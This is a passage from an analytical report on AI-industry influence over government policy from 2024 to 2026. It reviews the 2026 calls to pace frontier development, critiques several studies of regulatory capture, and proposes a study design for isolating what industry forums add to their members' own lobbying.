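The dates suggest that neither the WEF nor the American government was following the other. The alliance released its series on industries and a paper on national competitiveness in January 2025, the month Trump took office, but Li had already announced in June 2024, five months before the election, that both would come out that month. Trump had promised to scrap Biden's order even before Li's announcement.

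A shared cause is more plausible. By 2024 the companies that fund the WEF were buying AI as well as selling it, and wanted to know how to make it useful. Governments saw the same products and hoped for growth. The alliance had also worked on adoption advice from the start, through the group that IBM Consulting helped lead, so the WEF only had to expand that work.

Trump's election explains the date of the revocation, the attack on "woke AI" and the removal of references to misinformation from a technical guide. No forum can explain these, and the WEF had recommended none of them. The election does not explain why Macron, who had been president since 2017, also wanted less red tape, or where Trump and Vance got their views on regulation. The investors around the campaign are a more likely source of those views than the forums, but the evidence for the investors' influence is mostly personal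 connections.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Frontier risk had been the reason for the first summit, but it was now one subject among many. The Indian government organised the meeting around seven themes, including safe and trusted AI, skills, science, economic development and wider access to computing power.

Concern about risk returned in 2026 from inside the AI companies. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of their employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*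 (December 2026).

Amodei set out possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their labs. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal is far stricter than SB 53. It is also stricter than the licensing idea in the WEF's 2023 recommendations, which did not mention a power to stop training.

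Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, since a compulsory wait would hold back rivals trying to catch up with Anthropic. But the plan is only a proposal so far, and it would slow Anthropic too.

The letter and the proposal both bypassed the forums that had spoken for the industry in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum can take a common position only if its members accept it, and in 2025 most of them preferred not to raise evidence of risks with the White House. An employee can sign a letter, and a chief executive can write an essay, without waiting for the other companies to agree.

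## What studies of industry influence have measured, 2024 to 2026

Before David Sacks accused an AI company of regulatory capture, investors and executives had been making the same charge since 2023, sometimes in ways that seemed to serve their own interests. Between 2024 and 2026, several research teams looked for better evidence by interviewing policy experts, coding news articles, counting the sources in public comments and reading state committee reports.

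### Fifteen ways to influence a policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the 17 were with experts from the European Union or Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most for AI and what was missing from the list.

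The final list has 15 mechanisms. The last column of the table applies them to business-led forums, which Wei and colleagues did not do.

| Mechanism | What it means | Could a forum use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | Putting a case to officials directly | Yes, as the B7 does |
| Procedural obstruction | Stalling a rule with delays or lawsuits | Only where it has a formal role |
| Donations, gifts and bribes | Giving officials money or favours | Mainly through prestige, such as speaking invitations |
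| Private threats | Threatening lawsuits or bad publicity | Unlikely |
| Revolving door | Moving staff between government and industry | Yes, by hiring former officials |
| Agenda-setting | Stressing some problems and remedies over others | Yes, this is its main strength |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | Yes, by choosing what to publish |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with similar material | Yes, by coordinating its members |
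| Group identity | Officials favour people they see as their own kind | Yes, but slowly |
| Relationship networks | Officials favour people they know | Yes, through repeated meetings |
| Status | Officials favour people they look up to | Yes, by bringing them together with executives |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who advise officials | Yes, through seats on working groups |
| Private regulator capture | Influencing auditors and standards bodies | Yes, by writing shared technical practices |
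| Public relations | Appealing to the public | Yes |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists | Yes, through events and access |

Wei and colleagues report that agenda-setting came up as an important channel of industry influence in 15 of 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10, information management in nine, and media capture and status in seven each. Only one interviewee mentioned procedural obstruction, and none thought companies were using private threats.

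These numbers reflect what well-placed observers noticed, not how much any mechanism changed a law. The interviewees were not a random sample, and the list may have prompted them to mention things they would not have raised themselves. Many worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention. Even so, most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that would shut out smaller rivals, which only three discussed.

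An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus," because governments often defer to it. Trade associations can create the impression of such a consensus, even if their largest members decide what they say. A company speaking alone cannot do this, so a forum could add something to its members' own lobbying. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from a few remarks in interviews.

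Wei and colleagues also searched the literature and kept 120 articles that touched on industry influence over AI policy. Most covered the subject in a few sentences. One of the 120 was the WEF alliance's governance paper of January 2024.

### Why news reports cannot give a rate

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of 27 mechanisms. Forums could use several of them, including setting standards in a consortium that excludes other interested groups, sponsoring events, and publishing studies that lack scientific rigour. The list also includes conduct not aimed at changing policy, such as ignoring copyright or privacy law.

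The team applied the list to 100 news articles, 25 drawn at random from a collection that the project's experts had compiled and 75 taken from Reuters coverage around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. After discussing their differences, they settled on 249 instances. Because the two researchers agreed so little at first, another team using the same list could easily reach a different total.

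The choice of articles also had a large effect. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection and 3% of the Reuters articles, while the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. The experts had chosen articles about regulation and efforts to shape the debate, so their collection was bound to contain more of both.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. News reports alone cannot be used to calculate a rate, because journalists rarely write about meetings where nothing improper happened, so the total number of meetings is missing. Suppose companies meet officials of one ministry 1,000 times in a year and officials of another 50 times, and journalists report ten improper meetings at each. The counts are equal, but the rates are 1% and 20%. The true rates could be higher, because journalists miss some improper meetings.

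An instance is also not necessarily a case of capture, since a company can lobby for a bad rule and lose.

The count probably misses much of what forums do. To narrow thousands of search results, the team kept only Reuters headlines with at least one word from a list. The list included "OpenAI", "Google", "summit" and "antitrust", but not "forum", "alliance" or "partnership". A story about the Frontier Model Forum could enter the sample only if its headline contained a listed word.

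The average number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two around the first two summits to about three around the Paris summit. Companies may have become more active, but journalists may also have become more interested in what they were doing. Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but these counts don't support a conclusion that strong. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

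### The evidence that companies put on paper

People who worry about capture often assume that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea in November 2026. They collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from American federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, mass campaigns and duplicates. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared six kinds of commenter.

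Businesses cited sources less than any other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade bodies or coalitions.

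The study is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with references, but weaker evidence that companies lack an information advantage. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests may tell an agency something nobody else knows without citing anything. Companies can also share what they know in private meetings, which the study did not cover.

Tran and colleagues counted trade bodies and coalitions separately from individual companies, which makes their study unusually relevant to forums. In documents of equal length, these collective bodies cited 1.7 times as many sources as companies did, including 3.3 times as many legal sources and 2.3 times as many government ones. They did not cite significantly more research. The researchers suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies describing their own experience and associations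 arguing in the legal terms agencies use.

That would be a real difference in style between a collective body and its members, but Tran and colleagues could not test whether better-sourced comments had more effect, because many of the 40 requests never led to a rule. They cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may mention a comment only to protect its rule in court, so researchers who count such mentions as influence will overestimate it.

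### Who informed the state committees

American states have passed more AI laws than Congress has, and many began by setting up a committee. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found such committees in 31 states and analysed the 18 that had published reports. They concluded that industry had disproportionate influence.

The researchers' clearest figures come from New Jersey, where 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from academia and three from civic groups. Industry's 54% share is close to its 56% share of contributors to the WEF's Presidio Recommendations. For the other states, the researchers relied on their reading of the reports and gave no comparable count. Calling industry's presence "disproportionate" also requires a standard for what would be proportionate, because a committee that wants to know how AI works has reason to invite people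 who build it. The absence of unions and community groups from many panels is easier to criticise, since several of the same reports called for wide participation.

The researchers also compared the risks in the state reports with those in a database of 65 documents, mostly research papers, that classify AI risks.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
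| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons in the state reports, but 16% is closer to three reports out of 18.)

The states' neglect of weapons and loss of control resembles the gaps in the Presidio Recommendations. Industry's presence might help to explain it, but so might the states' limited responsibility for national defence and the fact that many of the committees were asked about government services and the local economy. Migineishvili and colleagues also chose research documents written to catalogue risks, which would be expected to mention more of them. The comparison shows which dangers the committees left out, but it cannot show that companies persuaded them to do so.

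### Safety as an argument for waiting

Companies can also influence regulation through the safety tools they build. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that tests of dangerous capabilities, training methods and open releases of models can draw regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land ahead of a wildfire to contain it. They do not claim that the tools fail to make AI safer. A test can catch a dangerous model and also help its developer argue that no law is needed.

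Their argument rests on selected examples. In one, Google told the European Commission in 2021 that the AI Act should not cover open-source software, and the final Act exempts much of it, though not high-risk systems. Google made the request before the exemption was adopted and did so through an official consultation, so there is a clear route by which it could have influenced the Act. But universities and volunteer developers had the same interest in an exemption, and Google was acting for itself, not through a forum.

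Yew and Judge give one example of a forum that lobbied. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and Oracle as well as non-profits and government organisations, asked California to add exceptions for open models throughout SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the request had no effect on the law. Even if legislators had granted it, it would have been hard to tell whether they were responding to the coalition or to Meta, which was itself lobbying against the bill.

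Another way to delay rules is to say that the science is not ready. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that methods for testing AI were so new that California should not legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compare calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent proposal for evidence-based AI policy had not disclosed their ties to companies, including Meta.

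The undisclosed ties are a fair reason for suspicion, but the argument for waiting can still be right, because a law that requires a bad test may do little good. Companies' later actions help distinguish caution from delay. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year after it had urged restraint, and in November 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing. These actions fit a real concern about timing better than a plan to avoid regulation, though this is only one company's record.

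### Did industry inform governments or narrow their choices?

Officials' accounts partly support the view that industry supplied knowledge that government lacked. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US environmental regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange, where former officials hired by the company for their experience of fighting cybercrime gave Congress "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, but they deliberately left beneficial influence out of their study, so their results cannot show whether industry did more good than harm.

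The argument that industry narrowed the options rests on which questions officials went on to ask. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, an AI ethics researcher, said the focus on generating text and images had allowed military, police and surveillance uses to be ignored. Other interviewees said companies preferred to argue over engineering details, which civil society groups could not easily follow. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that industry-centred expertise came to lead the American government's approach, and that much of the industry then fought even the narrow requirements of SB 1047. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the state committees hardly considered slowing or refusing AI adoption.

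Some companies have paid for technically trained staff to work in Congress. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that such expertise sometimes makes "the most extreme" forms of regulation less likely. When an option disappears, that alone does not show whether the staff kept Congress from adopting rules that would not have worked or helped to remove workable rules that would have cost companies money.

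### Separating a forum from its members

Companies that belong to forums also lobby for themselves. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. A government might adopt a forum's proposal because the forum's largest members had been asking for the same thing in private, so a researcher who credits the forum has to show what it added to its members' own lobbying.

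| Study | Separates forums from companies? | Follows a change in policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Discusses trade associations, but counts all industry influence together | No |
| Birhane and colleagues | Has a category for consortia | No |
| Yew and Judge | Gives one coalition as an example | In one example, about a company |
| Tran and colleagues | Yes, in comparing citations | No |
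| Migineishvili and colleagues | No | No |

Leach's study of Senate hearings, Leibowicz's interviews and the analyses of comments on Trump's action plan did not isolate a forum's effect either.

A forum might also strengthen a demand by showing that a whole industry supports it, or weaken it because the forum's members have to compromise. Licensing may be an example of weakening, since Microsoft supported it but the WEF's alliance did not take it up. A study that looked only for stronger demands would miss such cases.

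### A study that could measure the difference

Such a study would start from proposals, including failed ones, and not from laws that happen to look familiar.

1. **List the proposals.** Before looking at any draft law, the researchers list specific proposals that companies made on their own, and mark the ones that a forum later published too.
2. **Collect dated drafts.** They record when each proposal enters or leaves the government's text.
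3. **Check the contacts.** They use meeting registers, minutes and emails to separate officials' contacts with the forum from their contacts with its members.
4. **Hide the source.** People who do not know which proposals the forum supported judge whether each draft contains them.
5. **Judge the changes.** Independent engineers, who also do not know the source, decide whether a change corrected a technical mistake or removed a workable option.

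The first four steps would estimate what the forum added. The fifth would help show whether industry informed the government or narrowed its choices.

Suppose that companies made 100 proposals and a forum then published 50 of them.

| | In the draft before the forum's report | In the draft after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 proposals from companies and the forum | 10 (20%) | 25 (50%) | +30 points |
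| 50 proposals from companies alone | 10 (20%) | 18 (36%) | +16 points |

The government adopted more proposals from both groups, so some of the rise probably had nothing to do with the forum. The forum's estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 14 percentage points, or seven of the 50 proposals. A researcher who only counted matches between the forum's report and the later draft would have credited the forum with 25 proposals.

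The estimate assumes that both groups of proposals would have gained support equally without the forum. The forum might have chosen ideas that were already becoming popular, in which case the estimate would overstate its influence. Earlier drafts can partly test the assumption, which would be more believable if both groups had been gaining support at the same pace before the report. The researchers would also need to check whether companies lobbied harder for the proposals the forum had taken up.

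The European code of practice would suit this approach well, because the experts published successive drafts and held separate workshops for the companies. Different versions of the California and New York bills are also public. The White House commitments would be much harder to study, since no early draft has appeared. The public can generally request a former president's records starting five years after the administration ends, which for Biden is January 2030, and some papers may stay closed longer.

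Meeting records for a body such as the WEF will never be complete, because much of the contact is informal. Researchers could fill some of the gaps by interviewing the officials who wrote the drafts, preferably before showing them the forum's text. An official's unprompted account of where a phrase came from is better evidence than an answer to a direct question about whether a forum's report was influential.
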